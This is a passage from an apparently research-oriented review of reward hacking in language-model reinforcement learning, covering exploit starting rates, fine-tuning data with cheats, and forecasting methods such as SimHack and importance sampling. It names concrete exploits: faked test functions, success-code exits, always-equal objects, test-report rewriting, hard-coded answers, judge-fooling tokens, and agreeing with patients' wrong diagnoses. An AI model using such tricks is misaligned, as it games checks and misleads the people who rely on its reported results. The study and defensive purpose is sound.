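As a check, Pan and colleagues also varied other factors, each in a single task. Finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward in the traffic task, and more testing for infections lowered it slightly in the COVID task. They varied the number of training steps only in Riverraid, which is the closest they came to varying rollout volume. The proxy in that task gave too little weight to smooth movement. Proxy and true reward rose together at first, then the true reward fell with more training. Larger networks had not caused this fall with what seems to be the same proxy, so a test at one training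 length could have missed it.

Exploits were hard to predict from early samples. Pan and colleagues compared the proxy reward with the true reward on 30 rollouts, using checkpoints from the first 1% of training and from the point of highest proxy reward. The two rewards were positively correlated in most tasks, including some where the agent later exploited the difference between them.

### Why the published cases give no discovery rates

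The number of published exploits depends on how many runs people made as well as on how often a run finds one. People rarely write papers about runs that find nothing, so the number alone doesn't show that agents find exploits easily. Ten published exploits could come from 20 runs that each had a 50% chance of finding one, or from 1,000 runs that each had a 1% chance.

Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for a collection they call a "greatest hits". They say researchers usually fix such bugs and move on, so many exploits also go unreported. These two omissions push any estimate of how common exploits are in opposite directions, and nobody knows which effect is larger. The collection is also biased toward surprising exploits, because one that raises the score by 3% makes a poor story and may not be noticed.

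Papers that mention an exploit often leave out the numbers needed to calculate how often it occurred. OpenAI's account of CoastRunners doesn't give the number of runs or episodes. Pan and colleagues report that "some of the agents" used a simulator bug that stopped the plane at the start of a Riverraid level, but not how many. Mhammedi and Cohan found a new bug in Montezuma's Revenge and then made their search treat it as a failure, so their 100 published runs on that game can't show how often the search would otherwise have exploited it.

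The treasure-room bug is an exception, at 51 runs in 100, with a margin of about ten percentage points either way. Even that rate belongs to one bug, one budget and an algorithm built to find rare states, and an ordinary policy gradient would probably have done much worse. (Ecoffet and colleagues note that standard algorithms fail to solve the first level even with up to 22 billion frames.)

To measure exploit discovery properly, researchers would start with a known flaw, train many agents with different random seeds, and record every run, including those in which the agent found nothing. *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing* (2022) did part of this by planting bugs in a small game map and checking whether the search found them. The bugs were in the map, not the reward, but researchers could plant a reward exploit the same way.

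## Where a language model's starting exploit rate comes from and what it predicts

A language model begins reinforcement learning with habits it picked up from text, so it doesn't have to find exploits by random search. In the LeetCode problems described earlier, the shortest fake test function is about six tokens long. A program that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write those six in order about once in 10^30 tries. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B faked the tests or tried to in 0.09% of its rollouts, or about 1 in 1,100, presumably because it had read a lot of code that defines test functions.

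### What pretraining does and doesn't supply

Theorists describe this head start as coverage. Here the word means how much probability the starting model gives to responses that would earn high reward, not the share of problems solved. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it with a coverage coefficient:

C_cov = the largest value of π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over all prompts x and responses y

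The starting model is π_ref, and π\* is the policy that earns the most reward after subtracting a KL penalty. If π\* always gives one response and the starting model gives it once in 100,000 rollouts, the coefficient is 100,000. Informally, it is the number of responses you would have to draw from the starting model to get a high reward by chance.

Foster and colleagues prove that any method that works by sampling from the model needs at least roughly

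min(C_cov, exp(R_max/β))

samples, where R_max is the highest possible reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The second term appears because the penalty limits how much more probable π\* can make any response. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is a factor of about 22,000. Cleverer exploration can reduce the number of responses that someone has to score, but not the amount of sampling. The proof uses a simplified kind of policy, and like any bound of this type it describes the hardest problems in a class. It makes no assumption about whether a high reward is deserved, so it covers exploits as well as correct answers.

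*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that training a model to predict text tends to give it good coverage of that text. Chen and colleagues measure coverage by the probability that a response drawn from the distribution behind the training data is at least N times less likely under the model than under that distribution. If this probability is 1% for N = 100, then 99% of responses drawn from the data distribution are less than 100 times rarer under the model. Next-token prediction improves this measure as a side effect, and does so faster than it improves cross-entropy, the usual measure of prediction quality. Good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to work, where best-of-N means drawing N responses and keeping the best one. For GRPO, the paper claims only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

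Good overall coverage doesn't guarantee that a model will produce a very rare exploit. If test tampering makes up 1 in 100,000 of the responses in the data, a model could leave it out entirely and the coverage measure would worsen by only 0.001 percentage points. Chen and colleagues discuss a toy case in which an outcome has probability p\*. A dataset of 1/p\* examples has about a 37% chance of not containing the outcome, and a model fitted to it would then give the outcome a probability of zero. In their experiments on a graph puzzle, coverage sometimes got worse even while the model's predictions kept improving. Researchers therefore have to measure an exploit's starting rate, because neither the amount nor the quality of pretraining determines it.

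### Knowing about an exploit and using it

A model can know about an exploit but rarely use it. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) taught models about particular exploits, either by describing them in the prompt or by training the models on documents about them. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. A solution could exploit their programming environment by ending the program early with a success code, returning an object that counts as equal to anything, or adding a file that rewrites the test report.

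For the second method, the team generated about 70,000 documents, including fake news articles and blog posts, that described these exploits. Afterwards, the models mentioned the specific exploits in 25% to 30% of their answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0% to 7% before. But on programming problems with no hints in the prompt, they used the exploits extremely rarely, while the original models had never used them. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses the same method to imitate what a model might learn about its testing environment in earlier training.

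In some models that tiny rate was enough. Reinforcement learning made the exploits common in both Olmo models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters, in both runs of each. It did not do so in either of the GPT-OSS models, which have 20 and 120 billion. When the prompt described the exploits as well, all four models learned to use them, although the prompt also told them not to. (Some of the models also became misaligned in other ways, which is a separate question.)

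The comparison between the two families is confounded because the GPT-OSS models had already been through OpenAI's full post-training and the Olmo models had not. Golechha and colleagues also had to use larger groups and a looser upper clipping limit than when the prompt contained descriptions. Both changes should help most when an exploit starts out very rare.

A model can have a low starting exploit rate despite considerable ability to exploit, because it may not be inclined to use that ability. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types, then tested them on 13 other types. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. When it didn't ask, GPT-OSS 20B still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, while Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5%.

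This may explain why reinforcement learning produced so little cheating in EleutherAI's Qwen 3 runs. In one run, the gap between the flawed score and a secure one grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Some of that gap came from weak tests that passed code with unintentional bugs, rather than from cheating.

However, Qwen 3 models do learn to exploit other environments. The 4-billion-parameter version learned to fake run_tests() in every run on hard problems. This may be because the same fake works on every problem, so every success reinforces the same behaviour, whereas EleutherAI spread its problems over 26 exploit types. GPT-OSS has an equally mixed record. It cheated more than Qwen 3 in one set of experiments and did not cheat at all in another where Olmo did. How readily a model family learns one exploit seems to be a poor predictor of how readily it will learn another.

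### Exploits in the fine-tuning data

Developers often fine-tune a model on solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning begins, and those solutions can contain exploits. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Countdown-Code*, using an arithmetic game where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. One file contains the puzzle and the model's answer, and another contains the test. The model can edit both, so it can cheat by changing the puzzle or by making the test always pass.

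OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 example solutions. The researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test, which is common practice. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, had passed by cheating. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find an answer. The flawed test could not filter out these examples, because a successful cheat passes it.

Two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning without this fine-tuning. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six. Their cheating rates were still close to zero when reinforcement learning began, but several started cheating within 100 updates. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80% to 90% during training. When the researchers deleted the cheating examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct again, its cheating rate stayed near zero throughout. This is good evidence that the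 examples caused the cheating, at least in that model.

The same examples had little effect on some other models. Llama3.1-8B almost never cheated, and Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

Khalifa and colleagues then used sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Cheating rose most slowly at 5% in all three small models they tested, but Llama3.2-3B eventually cheated in about 80% of rollouts at every percentage. Its cheating rate had earlier stayed below 20% after it saw about 190 cheats among 15,599 examples, so the share of cheats seems to matter more than their number.

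The examples may also influence which exploit a model uses. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always cheated by disabling the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without the examples, always changed the target number and never modified the test. The two models differ in size, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, deliberately raised a model's starting exploit rates. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with another language model judging its answers. Some judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. Before any fine-tuning, only 19 of 174,760 responses, about 1 in 9,000, matched any of 14 such patterns. The researchers inserted each pattern into 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the fine-tuning examples, and the larger the share, the more often the model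 produced the pattern afterwards.

### Exploits that take more effort

An agent may have to search for an exploit before it can use it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, hid the answer to the word game Wordle in a file system that the agent could browse. At the easiest of six levels, the prompt gave the file's location. At the hardest, the file was encrypted and deep among decoys, with the key in a separate folder. The harder the file was to reach, the less often models read it. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 read it in all 30 attempts at the easiest level and in none at any other. (By the 3/n rule, zero in 30 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.)

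Roth and colleagues tested finished models, so their experiment measures how often the models would use an exploit at the start of a training run. Making an exploit harder to reach probably lowers its starting rate without removing the exploit. The rates also depended heavily on the type of exploit. Across 12 models, the average rate was 34.8% for bugs planted in a game's code, but only 3.8% for a file that let the agent insert text into its opponent's instructions. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden answer file, but it exploited planted bugs in 28% of attempts.

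In longer sessions, models could also discover an exploit and reuse it. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with full memory of earlier games. The models often needed several games to find the answer file, but after reading it once, they almost always read it again. For agents like these, the starting exploit rate per rollout depends on how long a rollout lasts.

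Instructions have less predictable effects. Telling the finished models to avoid hacks lowered their hack rate, but not to zero. Prime Intellect trained small models with a hidden bonus for the word "silver" and found that an instruction not to write about metals made the word take over sooner. The 1-billion-parameter model reached takeoff after 41 updates with the instruction and 64 without it. Mentioning metals may have made metal words more likely.

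### What happened after a start of 0.09%

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on 992 LeetCode problems with the run_tests() flaw. Each update used 256 rollouts, in 16 groups of 16. The 0.09% rate comes from an earlier version of this environment, in which fakes outnumbered correct solutions after roughly 80 to 100 updates in every run. At a constant rate of 0.09%, 100 updates would have contained about 23 fakes or attempted fakes, and most updates would have contained none.

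In the later version, the researchers trained ten models on each of several sets of problems, changing only the random seed, which mainly affects the order of the data. They counted a run as hacked if fakes eventually outnumbered correct solutions. On the hard set, where the model started with a score of 20%, all ten runs were hacked. On the easy set, where it started at 49%, six were hacked, and the exploit took over later, by about 70 updates on average.

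With ten runs per set, a gap of ten to six would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so it isn't conclusive. The evidence for the delay is much stronger (p < 0.001). Luck also matters, since the same model, problems and settings led to takeoff in some runs on the easy set and not in others.

Wong and colleagues extended the runs on the easy set from 400 updates to 800, which doubled their volume to about 205,000 rollouts. The rate of reward hacking hardly changed. The likelier reason seems to be that honest solutions had displaced the exploit by update 400, in which case extra rollouts would do little to bring it back. A lack of samples probably doesn't explain the result, because at a rate of 0.09% the first 400 updates would have contained about 90 fakes, although the rate may have been lower on the easy problems.

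### Planted words

Prime Intellect varied the starting rate more systematically by changing which word triggered the hidden bonus in stories about an ancient forest. It trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 1B for each word. Each copy trained for 100 updates with 128 stories per update, or 12,800 stories in total.

| Word | Starting rate | Expected uses in the first update | Updates until half of the stories contain it |
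|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | more than 100 (47.7% at 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 107 | 0 |

For starting rates above about 1%, Prime Intellect describes the relationship as log-linear, with takeoff coming three to five updates sooner for each doubling of the rate. A word that became 15% to 26% more common with every update would produce this pattern. It resembles the fixed-step rule, under which the time to takeoff grows with the logarithm of 1/p0. But only three words started above 1%, and "whisper" was already in most stories, so the evidence for the pattern comes largely from the other two.

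"Tuesday" needed more than 100 updates to reach half of the stories, but would have needed only 25 to 42 if the same pattern held for rarer words. The relationship steepens below 1% in Prime Intellect's own table, although Prime Intellect says it flattens. Each halving of the starting rate adds about 12 updates between "midnight" and "copper", and more than 55 between "copper" and "Tuesday".

The change occurs close to the starting rate that sampling arithmetic predicts. With 128 stories per update, a word with a starting rate of about 0.8% appears once per update on average. Below that rate, many updates contain no example to reinforce, and the time to takeoff should grow roughly in proportion to 1/p0, where p0 is the starting rate. "Tuesday" started at half the rate of "copper" and took a little over twice as long.

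"Tuesday" may also have been slow because it doesn't fit naturally into a fairy tale. As it spread, the model began writing a different kind of story. The frequencies of nine other words that Prime Intellect tracked changed by more than five percentage points, and "iron" rose by 20. "Copper" caused almost no such changes, since a forest story can easily contain a copper key.

Prime Intellect saw three phases in the runs with "silver". At first the word was almost absent, and the hidden bonus hardly varied within a group. Then the word spread to about half of the responses over about 20 updates. Finally it became nearly universal, and the variation disappeared again. The variation peaked within two updates of the word reaching half of the responses, because an all-or-nothing bonus varies most when half of the responses earn it. A developer who waited for the peak would therefore notice the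 exploit only when it was already common.

### Whether any exploit is rare enough to be safe

Prime Intellect concludes from these runs that no level of rarity is safe and that rare exploits are "just slow". Its data can't support such a general claim, because even the rarest word tested, "Tuesday", had a starting rate of 0.16%. At that rate, it would have appeared about 20 times in 12,800 stories without any reinforcement. An exploit with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would have had only a 12% chance of appearing even once in that many stories.

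The lowest rates are also uncertain. All six are multiples of 1/640, to the precision given, which suggests that the estimate for "Tuesday" came from one story in 640, or perhaps two or three in a larger sample. One in 640 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%, at 95% confidence. The same calculation for "copper" and "ocean" gives ranges that overlap almost completely with this one, so even the order of the three rarest words is in doubt. (The three higher rates are also multiples of 1/128, so they may come from a single batch. In that case the figure for "midnight" would rest on two stories.)

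The forest stories were also an unusually favourable setting for a rare behaviour. Prime Intellect gave the model an open-ended prompt and didn't score formatting rules as it did in its other experiments, so the planted word had little or no competition from an honest task, much like the exploit in the two-outcome model.

In other experiments, some rare exploits did not spread. When Lyu and colleagues trained their model without planted patterns, against a judge known to accept them, the patterns appeared 5 times in 76,800 rollouts and never became common. Six of the eight models in *Countdown-Code* didn't learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, and one of them, Llama3.1-8B, almost never cheated even after fine-tuning on examples. In the tool-switching puzzles, the rarest switches became even rarer during training.

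These failures are consistent with the weakest form of the claim, that a behaviour with a nonzero probability could become common in a long enough run. If a word with a starting rate of 1 in 100,000 behaved like "Tuesday", and the time to takeoff were inversely proportional to the starting rate, it would need roughly 16,000 updates, or two million stories, to take off. Some published runs are larger than that. But the estimate assumes that nothing else earns reward in the meantime, which is seldom true of a real training run.

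### When a higher rate doesn't mean an earlier takeoff

In Deng and colleagues' coding runs, a higher starting exploit rate did not always lead to an earlier takeoff, and the same starting model could behave very differently under different training settings.

One reason is that an attempted exploit may not earn reward. Lyu and colleagues tested 14 patterns at once, so they could see which one a model exploited first. In 12 of their 36 main runs, successful use of at least one pattern rose by five percentage points. The first pattern to rise that much was the one with the highest starting rate in only 2 of those 12 runs, and the one the judge accepted most often in 6. The pattern with the highest product of starting rate and acceptance rate was first in all 12. This product is the share of rollouts in which the pattern both appears and earns reward, so it better defines a starting exploit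 rate when rewards are unreliable.

Doubling this product roughly halved the number of updates before a pattern took hold, a much stronger effect than the three to five updates that Prime Intellect found for each doubling above 1%. The difference probably comes partly from the thresholds used. In the first experiment, a pattern that starts at 3% needs to reach only 8% to count. Its rate changes little over that range, so the time depends mostly on how fast the first few hundred rewards accumulate. A word that has to reach 50% spends much of its time growing faster and faster, so starting higher matters less.

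### Competition with the honest task

An exploit with the same starting rate can spread or fail to spread depending on how often the model solves the problems honestly. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs, with one run in each pair on hard problems, which the model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and the other on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times. In seven pairs, a pattern took hold only on the hard problems, and the reverse never happened. On easy problems, even patterns that earned reward about nine times per update failed to spread. An accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as large an advantage on the hard problems, because fewer honest attempts in its group succeeded.

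Difficulty can also raise the starting exploit rate. When Roth and colleagues made three puzzle games harder, for example by cutting the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two, most models cheated more. A hard problem may therefore make the model more likely to try an exploit and also give the exploit a larger advantage when it works.

In the experiments with "silver", Prime Intellect gave the model up to nine formatting rules, such as using no commas, and varied the scoring. The reward was a weighted sum of this visible score and the hidden bonus.

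| How the visible rules were scored | What happened to the visible score | Updates until half of the responses contain "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| All rules must be met | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | at its maximum from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule is enough | at its maximum from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

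The word spread fastest when the model couldn't improve its visible score, either because the task was too hard or because the score was already perfect. Prime Intellect describes this as competition for a limited learning signal. If the algorithm divides advantages by their standard deviation, that division produces the effect. Suppose the word adds 0.5 to the reward of one response in a group of 16. If all the visible scores are equal, that response gets an advantage of 3.87. If the visible scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the word adds only about 1.7 to the advantage.

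The differences in the table are modest, though, and the two settings in which the visible score kept improving differ by 19 updates. Without repeated runs, it is unclear how much of the ordering is luck. In a further experiment, Prime Intellect banned the letter "v", so any use of "silver" broke a rule. Even so, "silver" spread more readily, apparently because the ban also made the visible score harder to improve.

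The finding that very easy tasks encourage an exploit seems to conflict with the results of Lyu and colleagues and Wong and colleagues, in which easier problems protected against exploits, but the two kinds of exploit earn reward differently. A fake test function or a lone "{" replaces a correct answer and earns no more reward than a correct answer would, so it has an advantage of zero on a problem that the model always solves. The word "silver" earns a bonus on top of the task score, so when every response does the task perfectly, only the word makes their rewards differ. Adding easier problems should therefore help against exploits that replace a correct answer, but it may not help when a judge gives extra credit for flattery or length.

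Training can also make an exploit more common when it earns less reward than a correct answer. In a second environment, Wong and colleagues had Qwen3-4B answer patients' medical questions, half of which suggested a wrong diagnosis. Matching a physician's reference answer earned 1 point, and agreeing with the patient's mistake earned 0.5. The model already agreed with some mistakes before training, and it did so more often afterwards. At first, it answered only about a quarter of the standard training questions correctly, while agreeing with the patient is easy, so agreeing probably earned more reward on average for many of them.

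## Forecasting whether and when a run will turn to an exploit

When an exploit takes over depends on its starting rate, but also on competition from honest solutions, the order of the prompts and luck. A developer could measure the result by doing the whole run several times, but a forecast is meant to make that unnecessary. Researchers have tried to predict the result with less compute by simulating the run, estimating exploit rates too low to measure by counting, extrapolating from the riskiest prompts, and questioning partly trained models about exploits.

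### Simulating a run before doing it

Prime Intellect argues that reward hacking depends on the dynamics of training as well as on flawed rewards. Deng and colleagues built their simulator, SimHack, on a similar view. For each of the 992 LeetCode problems, it tracks the probabilities that a rollout solves the problem honestly, hacks, or does neither. The starting values come from 1,024 rollouts per problem, or about a million in all.

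In each simulated update, SimHack takes the next problems in the planned run and samples their rollout outcomes from the current probabilities. If each rollout on a problem has a 1% chance of a hack, a group of 16 contains no hack 85% of the time. SimHack then turns the outcomes into advantages, as GRPO does, and updates the probabilities for all 992 problems, including those outside the batch.

It stores each probability as the logarithm of its ratio to the probability of doing neither. If Δ is the change in this number since the start of training, then, apart from some smoothing over time, the update is

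Δ_next = Δ + η(AΔ + b)

Here η varies with the learning rate, b is the effect of the outcomes just drawn, and A determines whether earlier changes grow or fade. To calculate A and b, SimHack learns a few numbers for each problem that describe how strongly its outcomes affect other problems and how strongly it responds to theirs. A fake test function that earns reward on one problem can therefore make fakes more likely on a problem the run hasn't reached yet. Deng and colleagues fit these numbers to a few real runs, called reference runs, so that the simulated probabilities match the behaviour observed at each update. Because the draws are random, repeating the simulation gives a range of possible onsets.

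The forecasts were tested on 325 training runs of two Qwen3 models, which took about 9,000 GPU-hours. Most runs had the run_tests() flaw. In 20 others, the prompt showed a few example tests, and the model could earn full reward by hard-coding their answers.

For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, then forecast the onset for the 4-billion-parameter model under eight training recipes that differed in prompt order, learning rate or group size. The forecasts of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, and their rank correlation with the actual onsets was 0.85. For comparison, they also used five real runs of each recipe to predict another five. Those predictions were off by 23.5%, with a rank correlation of 0.67.

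The comparison with real runs is biased in the simulation's favour. If you split ten runs into two halves, one half tends to come out high when the other comes out low, so a forecast that matched all ten runs together would miss each half by only about half the distance between them. SimHack's error is about half of that 23.5% distance, so it did roughly as well as this test could measure. That is impressive, but it doesn't show that the simulation is more accurate than ten real runs.

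Both methods had an error of exactly zero for one of the eight recipes, which used a lower learning rate. Deng and colleagues record the last update as the onset when a run never reaches onset, so probably none of this recipe's runs reached it. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

SimHack had less of an advantage in forecasting early onsets, which matter most to a developer who can afford only one run. Its error score for the onset that 20% of runs reach first was 0.079, compared with 0.083 for the five real runs. (This score penalizes a forecast that is too late four times as heavily as one that is too early.)

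The reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, and one run of the larger model takes about 49, so after three recipes the simulator could have saved more compute than the reference runs used. This estimate excludes the million starting rollouts, about 20 times as many as an average run of the larger model generates at the default batch size. But a developer has to collect them only once for each starting model and doesn't have to train on them.

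Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to choose the order of the problems. They designed several orders by hand, picked four that scored well in the simulator, and tested them in real runs. Onset came 96.6% later on average than under four standard orders, and the share of honest solutions before onset was slightly higher. One standard order, which put the easiest problems first, led to an earlier onset than many of the others, likely because the hard problems then come together late in the run, where few honest solutions compete with the exploit. Another put the most hackable problems first. Including such orders in the comparison may make the delay look larger than it would against random order alone. The better orders also only delayed the exploit, which still took over after about twice as many updates.

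SimHack can also identify the problems from which hacking spreads most. In the runs with visible examples, wrong programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common and plain hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually took over. The highest-ranked problem asks for the number of ways to colour a grid. In one rollout on it, the model's program returned 580986 for a five-by-five grid and zero for nearly every other input.

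All eight recipes used the same problems and flaw as the reference runs. SimHack learns from runs in which an exploit has already spread, so it can't forecast whether a different exploit would spread. Its forecasts would also be less reliable for much rarer exploits. If a problem's 1,024 starting rollouts contain no hack, SimHack replaces the zero with a small positive number. An exploit with a rate of 1 in 100,000 on every problem wouldn't appear in the samples for about 99% of problems, so the forecast would depend heavily on that number.

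### Why larger groups had opposite effects in two studies

In the coding runs, onset could come earlier with 32 or 64 rollouts per prompt than with 16. But in the puzzle runs by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, larger groups made takeoff less likely. The results probably differ mainly because the two studies held different quantities fixed.

Deng and colleagues kept 16 prompts in each update, so raising the group size from 16 to 64 raised the number of rollouts per update from 256 to 1,024. Their listed settings go up to 1,024 rollouts per update, although their reported total of more than 19.3 million averages almost exactly 256. That total appears to be the number of updates multiplied by the default batch size. The puzzle runs that compared group sizes all used 512 rollouts per update, so quadrupling the group size cut the number of groups to a quarter.

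The expected number of successful groups fits both results. At a starting exploit rate of 0.09% on every prompt, it would be:

| Prompts per update | Group size | Rollouts per update | Expected successful groups per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 256 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 64 | 1,024 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 64 | 256 | 0.22 |

Raising the group size from 16 to 64 gives almost four times as many successful groups when the number of prompts is fixed, but slightly fewer when the number of rollouts is fixed. This drop was much larger in the puzzles because the rare switch could win in only about 5% of them, so large groups often contained several successes on the same puzzle. A fake test function works on any programming problem, so large groups should hinder it less, even with a fixed number of rollouts.

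The forecast also depends on whether time is measured in updates or rollouts. Suppose groups of 64 moved the onset from update 100 to update 50. The exploit would have taken over in half as many updates but after twice as many rollouts, 51,200 instead of 25,600. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* found a similar contrast in ordinary learning, with groups of 4 to 32. For a given number of distinct problems, groups of 32 gave the lowest test loss, but for a given amount of compute, smaller groups did better when the budget was small.

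Another possible explanation is that standard GRPO divides advantages by their standard deviation, which the puzzle runs normally didn't do. For the same number of prompts, increasing the group size from 16 to 64 roughly doubles the expected push towards a very rare exploit with this division, but raises it by only 5% without it. The division may therefore have strengthened the effect that Deng and colleagues saw.

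It probably doesn't explain why larger groups did worse in the puzzles. The puzzle runs that did use division, with groups of 4 and 256, needed more successful groups to take off, and the number of successful groups still predicted takeoff better than the number of successful rollouts. If division had made large groups more effective on a fixed budget, the group count should have predicted takeoff less well. (Combined with a strong KL penalty, division hardly raised the number needed, so its effect isn't simple.)

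A direct test would compare coding runs that use 16 groups of 16 with runs that use 4 groups of 64, with and without division. Neither study did this. Testing more than two group sizes would be better, since the effect may not rise or fall steadily with group size. Plyusov and colleagues measured how much training reduced the probability of correct solutions that were rare at the start. The reduction was smallest with groups of 2, largest with groups of 8, and in between with groups of 32.

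### Estimating rates that are too small to count

To have a 95% chance of finding an exploit that appears in one rollout in a million, you need about three million rollouts. Importance sampling aims to need fewer by drawing from a different distribution, in which the exploit is more common, and then correcting for the difference. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling on small transformers and found that it beat both ordinary sampling and a method that extrapolates from the model's internal scores.

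EleutherAI applied the idea to coding exploits. Its method takes the opening words of a piece of reasoning from the proposal, has the tested model continue from there, and checks whether the result is an exploit. The estimate for one problem is

estimated exploit rate = average of E × p(y)/q(y)

where y is the opening, p(y) is its probability under the tested model, q(y) is its probability under the proposal, and E is 1 if the continuation is an exploit and 0 otherwise. If an opening is 1,000 times as likely under the proposal as under the tested model, an exploit that follows it counts as a thousandth of an exploit. EleutherAI then averages over problems.

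A good proposal must produce openings that lead to exploits but that the tested model might plausibly have written. EleutherAI made one by fine-tuning a copy of the model on exploit solutions with the reasoning left out. When this copy, the donor, reasons again, its reasoning tends to lead to exploits while still resembling the original model's. Five words from the donor raised the exploit rate from about 0.03% to 4.1%. Five words written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the same purpose raised it only to 0.5%, and they were typically about 400,000 times less probable under the tested model.

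The tested model was GPT-OSS-20B, which EleutherAI gradually taught to exploit by supervised fine-tuning. EleutherAI had earlier found reward hacking hard to produce with reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning also gave a more predictable learning curve. At each checkpoint, the researchers compared the estimate with the rate they measured by ordinary sampling:

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate | Error |
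|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% | about 100,000 times too low |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% | 60 times too low |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% | 90,000 times too low |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% | 35 times too low |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% | 5.5 times too low |
| 100 | 110% | 44% | 2.5 times too high |

In the first three rows, the estimates were too low by about two to five orders of magnitude. The measured rate at the first checkpoint is uncertain because it is based on very few exploits in about 10,000 attempts, but that can't explain an error this large. The estimates became reasonably accurate only once exploits were common enough to find by ordinary sampling. They can exceed 100% because a few openings with large weights can dominate the average.

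The estimator is in theory unbiased, meaning that its average over endless repetitions would be correct, but a single estimate can be far off if the proposal almost never generates the openings that lead to most of the model's real exploits. Suppose 99% of the exploit probability comes from openings that the proposal generates once in a million samples. An estimate from a thousand samples would then nearly always be about 100 times too low. Very occasionally, one of those openings would turn up and make the estimate far too high.

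EleutherAI had hoped that a very low estimate might show that a run was unlikely to produce a reward hacker, but the estimates are too inaccurate for that for now. For a run of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's size, the first estimate in the table implies about a 2% chance of sampling even one exploit, while the measured rate implies about 1,500 exploits.

The researchers found a likely cause by searching the model's reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the 56 exploits they found came from reasoning without any such word, compared with 16.7% of 192 at checkpoint 44. Most early exploits looked accidental, as if the model had tried to solve the problem and happened to write code that the checker wrongly accepted. The donor's openings mostly led to deliberate exploits, so they missed the seemingly accidental route that was more common early on. A monitor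 that looks for suspicious reasoning would presumably miss many of these early cases too.

The trend in the estimates was more useful. For each type of exploit, EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the measured rate would ever pass 10%. In pairs of one type that later passed 10% and one that didn't, the first had the steeper slope 90% of the time with checkpoints up to about the sixth, and every time with checkpoints up to about the fourteenth. At the later cutoff, openings from an unrelated donor model gave 82%, and those written by Claude did about as well as guessing.

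EleutherAI points out that this prediction task was easy. It had only 16 cases, and eight of the ten negative cases came from models the researchers had never trained to exploit. The slopes may therefore have mostly distinguished one kind of training from another. Within a single reinforcement learning run, a forecaster would have to tell exploits that will spread from exploits that won't, and only two of the negative cases tested anything like that. The size of the error also changed more than a thousandfold between neighbouring checkpoints, which could easily hide a real trend.

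A newer method does not need a donor. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and repeatedly redirect sampling towards partial responses that seem more likely to end in the rare event. This could work for exploits that begin with innocent reasoning, if the partial response contains some sign of the exploit to come.

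### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A forecaster can measure how often a behavior occurs on each of many prompts and extrapolate from the prompts with the highest rates, instead of trying to measure very small rates. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* does this for deployed models, which may receive millions of times as many queries as a safety test contains.

The method starts with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the behaviour of interest. It converts each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern:

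ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

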